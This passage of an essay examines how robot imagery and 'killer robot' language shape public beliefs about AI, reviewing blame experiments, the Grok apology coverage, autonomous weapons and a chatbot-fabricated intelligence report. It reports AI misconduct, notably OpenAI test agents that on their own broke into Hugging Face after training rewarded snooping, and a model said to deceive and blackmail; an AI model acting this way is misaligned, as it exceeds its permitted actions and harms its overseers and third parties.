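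Brewer and colleagues did find links between watching science fiction and support in particular groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, those who often watched science fiction had a predicted support score of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for those who seldom watched it. Among people who didn't follow technology news, the two scores were almost the same. Science fiction fans who often discussed new technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who seldom discussed it (2.65).

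Brewer and colleagues think that favourable news may have helped fans dismiss the menacing machines as exaggerated, and that conversations may have focused on the menacing ones because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. These links explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in support, so fans' support for AI probably depends much more on other things than on what they watch.

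Another 2022 study, by Nader and colleagues, looked more directly at beliefs, using focus groups and an online survey of Americans about AI in entertainment. People who thought that films and television depicted AI realistically were more likely to see it as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that would take jobs or carry out surveillance. Critics would predict this pattern, but beliefs could also affect how realistic the films seem, since someone who already expects a robot apocalypse will find *The Terminator* realistic.

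### Watching a whole film

A film lasts much longer than a glance at a picture, so it might teach people more. For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 German students to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his service robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has invented time travel.

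The students who had watched *Robot and Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot was. Those with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later. This is the best evidence that a film can change how people think about robots beyond the day they watch it. But a clear idea can be wrong, and the researchers didn't test whether the film had taught the students anything true about real robots. The sample was also small, and the robot in the film is friendly. The study therefore doesn't show that *The Terminator* teaches people to expect a robot revolt, though it makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

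Stories can also teach people false facts. Appel and colleagues describe several experiments in which people read a story and then used information from it, some of it incorrect, to answer quiz questions about the real world. Rapp and other researchers found that people did this less when the story was fantastical than when it was realistic. A viewer may therefore learn less about computers from Skynet's war in a ruined future than from a realistic office drama. If so, the more realistic films that critics ask for would also need to be more careful about the facts.

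### Chatbots that seem human

Other researchers have tested whether people react differently to AI when it seems human. These experiments vary the wording of an article or the design of a chatbot, but none varies a news picture. They are more relevant to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something that is not human, than to killer robots.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors had. Versions of the article stressed either the benefits or the risks. They described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

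Among people who read about the risks, the precise, mechanical description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with neither description. The warm description raised it by 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Among people who read about the benefits, neither description raised trust. The mechanical description therefore seems to have reassured people, but only those who had read about the risks.

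In the second experiment, 868 people read an article and then talked to a chatbot. Some talked to Kai, which had a human portrait and chatted warmly, and others talked to InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and kept to the facts. People who talked to Kai felt a stronger personal connection, by 0.54 points, but did not find it significantly more trustworthy, credible or useful. This suggests that people can feel more attached to a chatbot without believing it more, at least after one short conversation.

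*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) studied 1,256 people, most of them American, who received investment advice from one of eight versions of a chatbot. The versions varied in picture, name and conversational style. The most human version was called David and had a photograph of a man. People rated it 0.57 points out of seven more human than the most mechanical version, but trust did not differ significantly among the eight versions.

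Reani and colleagues found that people who saw the chatbot as more human rated its advice as slightly riskier overall, by about 0.08 points for each extra point of perceived humanity. These people also tended to think the chatbot more competent, and people who thought it competent saw less risk in its advice, but a link in the opposite direction outweighed this. The researchers could choose at random which chatbot people met but not how human it seemed to each of them. Someone who trusts easily may also be quick to see a person in a machine, so these links don't show that seeming human causes trust.

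### What comes to mind

Even if pictures don't change how much people support AI, they could affect what people think it is. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported in 2019 that 42 per cent of people in a national survey in Britain could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Poles asked for examples of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car, according to *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*.

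In 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans what first came to mind when they thought about AI. The table shows some of the answers, and an answer could fall into several categories.

| What people mentioned | Number of people | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 554 | 29% |
| Computers | 245 | 13% |
| AI taking over or ending the world | 56 | 3% |
| Amazon's Alexa | 45 | 2% |
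| Surveillance | 39 | 2% |
| Job losses | 38 | 2% |
| The Terminator or Skynet | 35 | 2% |
| HAL or *2001* | 10 | 0.5% |

Robots thus came to mind very often, but killer robots did not. Someone who answered "robots" may have been imagining a vacuum cleaner. Many answers were only a word or two long, so people may have had other ideas they didn't write down. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention a film, but no more likely to mention dangers such as job losses or the end of the world. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits.

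All these answers are from before ChatGPT, and someone who uses a chatbot every day might now think of that first. More recent surveys have asked about worries rather than images. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Americans' strongest concern about AI science was that it would have unintended consequences, and their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Unintended consequences sound more like a misspecified goal than a revolt, but the phrase could also include Skynet, whose makers didn't intend a war. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people to react to ready-made hopes and fears, one of which was an uprising, and most of the fears naturally worried people. Neither survey shows how people think a disaster would begin.

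People also learn different things from the same films. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a focus group on AI in health care in which one participant, who had probably first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, said they represented "a fantasy world". The Future of Life Institute has reason to expect this sort of reaction. One participant can't show how common it is, but a survey only about fear would miss it.

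### The experiment that is missing

A search found no experiment that showed people different pictures and then measured what they thought makes AI go wrong, though one may exist.

Measures of support for AI are a poor substitute for measures of what people believe about how it fails. Suppose one woman wants to ban AI because she thinks it will come to hate us, and another because she thinks companies are careless. They would have the same score on Bingaman and colleagues' scale. If a picture of the Terminator converted the second woman to the first one's view, it would have done what critics fear, but her score would not change. The weak results for support therefore count against the idea that pictures make people much more hostile to AI, but they provide little evidence about whether pictures give people the wrong explanation of how AI fails.

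*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested several written definitions of AI on the public. The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. Overall, 21 per cent of participants said that their understanding of AI had changed. Researchers could measure how robot pictures affect such beliefs by asking similar questions after showing people pictures instead of definitions.

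A simple version would give everyone the same article about the ChatGPT update that flattered its users. Some readers would see a Terminator above it, and others a friendly android, a chat window or no picture. The researchers would then ask readers why the chatbot had behaved as it did. Coders who didn't know which picture each reader had seen would sort the answers into causes such as ill will, consciousness, a badly chosen goal and human carelessness. If 20 per cent of those who saw the chat window blamed ill will or consciousness, and 25 per cent of those who saw the Terminator did, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,100 readers for each picture. That is more than twice the size of Bingaman and colleagues' picture groups, but an online survey could easily recruit that many.

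This would still test only the effect of a single viewing. News websites often show readers different headlines at random to see which gets more clicks. An editor could do the same with pictures for several months, then ask subscribers what they think makes AI dangerous.

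## Does the robot hide the company behind it?

People who think a machine did harm out of ill will may not ask who built and sold it. Critics of the AI industry say robot pictures protect companies in this way. They object to the effect on decisions as well as beliefs, since juries, regulators and voters help settle who pays for the harm and who has to change.

The argument is that when a picture or sentence presents the machine as the actor, readers credit it with intentions and blame it instead of the people who designed, tested and sold it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. People who think of the car as human-like may talk about its poor judgement, even though the responsibility lies with the developers, the company or the operators. In the extreme, companies could escape blame by attributing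 failures to their AI "agent".

Air Canada tried something close to this after a chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline denied that it was liable. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this suggestion remarkable and ordered Air Canada to pay.

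The website AI Myths, introduced in Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 harmful myths about AI*, lists "AI has agency" as one of its eight myths. It argues that the idea spreads accountability too thinly and hides the human labour behind AI systems. Creatives Unite's *We're talking about AI all wrong* connects humanoid pictures with an older misconception, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called "autonomous technology" in 1977. But the creator of AI Myths doesn't think any of the eight is simply false, and regards the division of agency between people and machines as a tricky philosophical problem.

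The argument's weak point is that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to hand out. When a dog bites a child, most people blame the owner as well as the dog. A headline can also attribute bad intentions to a machine without hiding the company. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, lists headlines that treat chatbots as if they had intentions. One of them, "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail", begins with the company's name.

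### The nearest person

Sometimes people blame neither the machine nor the company, but a human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the system.

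Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report on the official findings mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end.

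Elish sees the same danger in the death caused by Uber's self-driving car in 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency, and soon faced possible criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, although its engineers had turned off the car's emergency braking. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Killer-robot imagery had little to do with either case. Coverage of Three Mile Island made the plant seem basically sound and its staff careless. A picture of a menacing robot above the story might at least have made readers suspicious of the machinery.

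### Experiments on blame

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate, after promoting it as the work of an algorithm. A French art collective had chosen, printed and sold the picture, apparently using code from Robbie Barrat, a young programmer who had put it online and got none of the money.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether describing AI as an artist rather than a tool changes who gets credit or blame. Some participants read about a human artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI that was itself the artist. In some versions the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. The published statistics imply that at least 320 people took part.

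People who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less. They also held the technologist, who created the learning algorithm, more responsible, and gave that person a bigger share of the fine or award. So describing the machine as an agent moved responsibility away from its user and towards its maker, which critics of the industry would not expect. Epstein and colleagues point out that the two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in the language, so we can't tell which mattered.

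In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 American students about a chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. The story had two versions, which differed mainly in grammar. In one, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the chatbot merely generated the recommendation. The students then rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 100.

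The company got the most blame in both versions, averaging 72 when the chatbot was the actor and 69 when it was a tool, while the chatbot averaged 50 and 49. In a statistical model that accounted for people's experience with AI, making the chatbot the actor did reduce the company's share of responsibility. This is weak support for the critics, because the company's average blame was slightly higher in that version. Both versions also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which reminded every reader that a company was involved.

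*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube. Half read a version about how the systems "think" or "make predictions", and the other half read the same content in more mechanical language. Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for invented harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings.

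Another 97 people read articles warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but they held developers about as responsible as before. This is some evidence against the worry that warnings of catastrophe distract people from companies. But they read the articles in a single session, and Hou and colleagues say that years of such language might have an effect that one session didn't.

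People respond more strongly to what the machine does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

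Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or failed to run any tests. People again blamed the user less and the AI more when the AI had chosen the method, but their view of the developer hardly changed.

| | What the researchers varied | Blame for the AI | Blame for its user | Blame for its maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | AI as artist or as tool | Higher | Lower | Higher |
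| Petersen and Almor | Chatbot as actor or as tool | Higher only among people with little AI experience | No clear change | Slightly lower in the model, but not in the averages |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or mechanical language | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Carro and Lagnado | AI chooses the method or follows orders | Higher | Lower | Little change |

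These experiments suggest that when people see a machine as the actor, they may blame its user less, but usually not its maker. They don't always blame the user less, though. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, British participants blamed people more for producing harmful writing with a language model than without one.

None of the experiments tests leaving the company out, which is the simplest way to hide it. The researchers told participants about a maker and then asked how responsible it was. Someone who sees only a robot and the words "rogue AI" has to think of the company unprompted. Researchers could test this better by showing people a headline that doesn't name the company and asking who should put things right, without giving them a list of possible answers.

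### When jurors can't blame the machine

The best evidence for the critics comes from an experiment about compensation. American law doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so an AI can't be sued or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

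In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors blamed the AI. In the second, some of that blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

A small shift in blame can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror puts 40 per cent of the fault on the company, 30 per cent on the user and 30 per cent on the AI. When told to leave out the AI, she moves 25 of its points to the company and 5 to the victim, who perhaps should have checked a suspicious message. If the injury is worth $100,000, the victim would get $95,000 in most American states. In the few that still bar compensation for anyone even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing.

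The researchers didn't vary any pictures, so this experiment doesn't show that robot pictures make jurors blame machines. They also invited everyone to blame the AI at first, which a real court would not do. Jurors who had never had that option might have blamed the victim just as much.

### The apology that Grok wrote

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis, reported by Bloomberg, which found that Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one 24-hour period. Some of the images were of children.

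Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", and Reuters used "Grok says" in its own headline, which it later changed. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* explained that a user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". When another user asked for a "defiant non-apology", Grok produced one that advised offended people to log off. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) did tell readers that a user had requested the apology and that xAI had not posted it.

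The company's only reply to reporters was an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Parker Molloy argued in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* that this reply should have been the story. She thought the headlines spared the people who had chosen to make Grok less restricted than its competitors and to give it a "Spicy Mode" for sexually suggestive material. In *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, Lorenz (2026) compared the coverage to quoting Google's search results as a statement from Google. She also quoted the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters who asked the company for comment and were left with only Grok's text.

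Readers could easily conclude that xAI had admitted fault, and at least one outlet did. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* reported that "the people behind the chatbox" had apologised. xAI had made no apology, so Grok's words misrepresented the company more than they hid it. CNBC also repeated Grok's claim to be "urgently fixing" the problem. Days later, according to Techdirt, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok had published in under five minutes.

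The headlines did little to protect xAI from blame, however. Several included Musk's name, and Christopher's *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* mentioned both the owner and the bot. International Business Times UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* reported that users blamed Musk and xAI's developers. Within days, Chan's (2026) *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash* reported protests from governments. Fortune ran the article with a photograph of Musk behind a phone, not of a robot. A Brazilian legislator asked prosecutors to investigate X, which eventually blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing.

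Musk is one of the most famous people in the world, so his company was unlikely to escape notice. A lesser-known firm might have benefited more from its chatbot's apology.

### "Rogue" agents and OpenAI

Headlines about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face differed in whom they presented as the attacker. The Media Line's was "OpenAI Goes Rogue in 'Unprecedented' Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing". A month later, the news agency AFP used "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report", which names no company except the victim. Fortune's headline, "OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face", presents OpenAI as an investigator, so a hurried reader might think the rogue AI belonged to someone else.

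The "Skynet Day" article on the WTOP website says first that OpenAI "hacked into Hugging Face" and then, within three paragraphs, that a "rogue" system did it "on its own". A few headlines aren't enough to establish which version was more common, but they show that writers with the same facts could choose either.

Both versions are misleading. "OpenAI hacks startup" suggests that someone at the company planned the break-in. "Rogue" suggests that the agents defied a company that had otherwise done its job. That word leaves out OpenAI's own part, including training that rewarded snooping and managers who misunderstood an early warning.

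The word "rogue" could also matter in court. Negligence generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a machine that goes rogue sounds unforeseeable. Whether the early warning at OpenAI made the break-in foreseeable depends on the evidence, and headline writers shouldn't prejudge it.

There is little sign that talk of rogue agents has kept regulators away from the companies. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. But according to Axios, the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it isn't evidence of how coverage of the attack affected anyone's view of who was to blame.

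### When the machine really is the actor

The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* calls this view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Each view fits one of the two cases. Grok produced the pictures that users asked for, much as a tool would. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and they found the target and the method themselves. An account that left out the agents would hide the most important fact about the incident, that a system under test did something its makers had not ordered.

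People who hold a machine responsible may be noticing who made the decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* asked 300 people about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, people's ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7, and their ratings of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. That is reasonable if the human had less control. It would be a mistake only if people forgot that somebody had decided to give the AI so much to do.

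Calling the machine the actor doesn't excuse the company. Dennett made a similar point about HAL, whose makers could share the blame for murders he chose to commit. Under existing law, an employer usually has to pay when its delivery driver runs someone over on a round, even though it never told him to. Likewise, OpenAI could accept that its agents chose to break in and still owe Hugging Face compensation.

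Accurate wording would therefore say what the system did and what the company decided. For example, a report could say that agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had weakened their safeguards for the test. One on Grok could say that xAI's chatbot had made sexualised images of children and that the company would not comment. This needn't make headlines longer. "OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face" has seven words, and AFP's headline had ten.

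## Does the term "killer robots" fit real military AI?

Diplomats and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which journalists usually call killer robots. Because people build these weapons to kill, the phrase is less of an exaggeration here than in a headline about a chatbot. It may still mislead readers about what the weapons are like and how they fail.

### What an autonomous weapon is

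Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that this definition depends on what the weapon does, not what it looks like. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target description that people gave it in advance, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

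A weapon that chooses and attacks targets on its own doesn't need AI. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto an enemy radar when it detects the radar's signal. A drone that uses a lot of AI is not autonomous in this sense if a human pilot still chooses the target and decides to strike.

Ukraine's drones are somewhere in between. In August 2026 the country's defence ministry put the number of AI and computer vision systems that its forces used for strikes at over 70, according to Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. Typically, a pilot chooses a vehicle and flies a small drone towards it, and the software locks on so that the drone can finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. But software can also pick out vehicles and soldiers itself, which may leave the pilot only to approve its choice. According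 to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, though manufacturers expect people to keep deciding what to strike.

News reports differ on whether weapons that attack without human control have been used. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. A few days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had already been used, though not widely. This is hard to verify from outside, because a wrecked drone looks the same whether or not someone approved its target. In 2021 a UN panel described Turkish drones in Libya as programmed to attack without a link to their operators, but it didn't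 establish that they had killed anyone that way.

Two of the best-known military AI systems, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, have no weapons. The Israeli army has said that it uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly, and the system mainly recommends buildings. Lavender came to public attention in April 2024, when six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. In both accounts, people approved the strikes and ordinary aircraft dropped the bombs.

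The T-800 is the model of Terminator that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays.

| | What it looks like | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-800 | A muscular man | Hunts and kills one named person | Run |
| Harpy | A small aircraft with triangular wings | Finds a radar and dives onto it | Choose the area and launch it |
| Ukrainian drone with lock-on | A hobbyist's drone carrying explosives | Follows the target and completes the attack | Choose or approve the target |
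| Gospel | Software | Recommends buildings to bomb | Approve and carry out the strike |
| Lavender | Software | Marks people as suspected militants | Approve and carry out the strike |

### A campaign with a memorable name

Human Rights Watch called its 2012 report on autonomous weapons *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. It then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations launched in London in April 2013. The official term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", would have made a poor slogan. The campaigners brought a model robot with a head and arms to the launch, which gave photographers the kind of picture that critics object to.

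Some opponents thought the campaign exploited a fear that came from films. The writer Joshua Foust argued that American science fiction, from *The Terminator* to *The Matrix*, had taught people that machines acting without human input would be humanity's downfall, and that some people opposed autonomous weapons for this reason. A Forbes headline in 2013 called killer robots a "meme". Other critics objected that the name prejudged whether such weapons were acceptable. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a machine without fear or anger might commit fewer atrocities than a frightened soldier. Calling the machine a killer makes that possibility hard to consider fairly.

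In a 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter replied to Foust that Hollywood has many lethal robots that audiences love, including R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the reformed Terminator of the second film. If films determined opinion, she argued, people could just as well have wanted robots like R2-D2 in the military. She suspected that people invoke the Terminator because they already worry about machines deciding to kill. One reader replied that the good robots are mostly good because they destroy bad ones. That is a fair point about the films, but it doesn't show that they cause opposition to autonomous weapons. The survey experiments on the "killer robots" label, including Carpenter's own, suggest that it has little effect on opinion.

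For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed the campaign's leaders and observed its events, because scholars had rarely checked claims about films and policy against what policymakers and activists do. The organisers were willing to use films in public. In 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote articles titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

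### The general and the hobby drones

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, also made the comparison when he spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of what to do about machines that could decide for themselves to kill. The next year he told senators that he didn't think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life, though he was not campaigning for a ban.

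The New York Times used Selva's phrase in a headline that October. The article described a Pentagon test in which a six-rotor drone, of a kind sold on Amazon, flew around a mock village with nobody steering it and picked out men carrying replica rifles.

The Future of Life Institute, which had complained about pictures of armed robots, showed small drones instead in *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of about eight minutes made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers soon use such drones to kill senators of one party and students who have shared a political video. The institute showed the film to diplomats in Geneva.

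*Slaughterbots* gets the size, price and shape of the weapon much closer to reality than *The Terminator* does, and the danger it shows is deliberate misuse rather than a machine revolt. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, objected that the plot depends on governments mass-producing the drones, terrorists obtaining them in large numbers, and nobody developing a defence. The film also leaves out the most common worry about real systems, which is that they will mistake one person for another.

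### How these weapons fail

Mistaken identity is a particular danger because civilians usually outnumber soldiers. If a drone's software recognises 95 per cent of soldiers and mistakes only 2 per cent of civilians for soldiers, a drone searching a town of 100 soldiers and 10,000 civilians will pick out 95 soldiers and 200 civilians. About two-thirds of its targets will be civilians.

A machine that correctly recognises a soldier must also tell whether he is wounded or surrendering, because the laws of war protect such soldiers. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told WGCU that machines can't read signs of injury or surrender from context as people can. On camera, a man crawling towards a rifle may look much like one crawling away from it.

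An operator who must approve each target can prevent some of these mistakes, but only with enough time and a reason to doubt the machine, and Lavender's critics say its operators had neither. The officers who spoke to +972 said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would be 3,700 people if it marked 37,000. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. That check could show that a militant's phone now belonged to his wife, but not that it belonged to his brother. The Israeli army disputes this account of how analysts worked.

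People trusted machines too much before modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified both planes as missiles. Thorne cites the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The crews would have had very little time to question the classification, because missiles arrive quickly.

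War also gives each side a reason to take people out of the process. If jamming can stop a drone that has to wait for its pilot's approval, the side that lets its drones carry on alone will hit more targets. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reported that the United States hit over 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, on the first day of its war with Iran in 2026. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone thought about each one. But a commander who wants to keep up that pace will find it hard to insist on slow checks, so the risk is partly structural.

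### The Chinese ship

One alarming military AI story of 2026 involved a chatbot. On 18 September, CNN reported that false intelligence had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran that spring.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Its answer combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI, and found the mistake.

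CNN relied on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source said that the false report "almost started a war". Boarding a ship does not necessarily lead to war, and nobody knows how China would have responded.

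Officials did not confirm the account. The Pentagon and the special operations command in the Pacific did not respond to CNN, and American forces' Middle East headquarters did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, although a former official told CNN that the government's tools were mostly copies of commercial ones.

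If the account is right, an ordinary error became dangerous because of how it was presented. People have some doubt about a chatbot's guess on a screen, but the same guess formatted as an intelligence report looks as if an expert has checked it. Thorne says the people in the process merely became another stage through which the error passed, which is slightly unfair to the officials who stopped the operation. Human checking did work, but very late. Thorne proposes labelling AI output and testing it against independent sources before anyone acts on it, which would have moved the check to the beginning.

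### Two more years in Geneva

Countries discuss autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any of its 128 members can block them. In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

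UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of the year. At a five-yearly conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed this, and most of those present supported a binding agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the viewpoint of a treaty advocate. At about two in the morning, under the draft, countries were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

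The countries gave themselves two years for this work, though the United States had wanted five. The agreement doesn't settle whether the result will be binding. At the end of November 2026, the general laws of war applied to autonomous weapons, but no treaty dealt specifically with them. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines in the 1990s.

The talks give little support to Foust's worry that science fiction would distort decisions about these weapons. Public fear of Terminators, if there was much, has not led to a ban after more than a decade, and Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" is easier to explain by its wish to keep developing the weapons.

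### The right question about the wrong machine

The term "killer robots" fits the moral question of whether a machine should kill someone without a human deciding that this person should die. The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. These demands don't depend on machines becoming conscious or hating anyone.

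The word "robot" is more of a problem, because it directs attention to whatever fires the shot. In Gaza that was often an ordinary aircraft with a pilot, and for the Chinese ship it would have been armed people in a boarding party. Someone who asked whether either case involved a killer robot would correctly be told no, and might conclude there was nothing to worry about. Similarly, the expert text of September 2026 leaves out the use of AI to select targets, as the Israeli army did in Gaza, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

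The phrase isn't to blame for that gap, since governments that use such systems have their own reasons for leaving them out. The campaigners now warn about AI that helps choose targets as well as about weapons that act alone. A plainer name, such as "weapons that choose their own targets", would still raise the moral question without suggesting a metal soldier, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that misreads a list of cargo.

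## What do image reformers propose, and has it worked?

The best-organised attempt to change how the media picture AI has produced a guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023). Dihal and Duarte object to pictures of androids with guns partly because real autonomous weapons don't look like that. They also advise against glowing brains, falling computer code and the colour blue.

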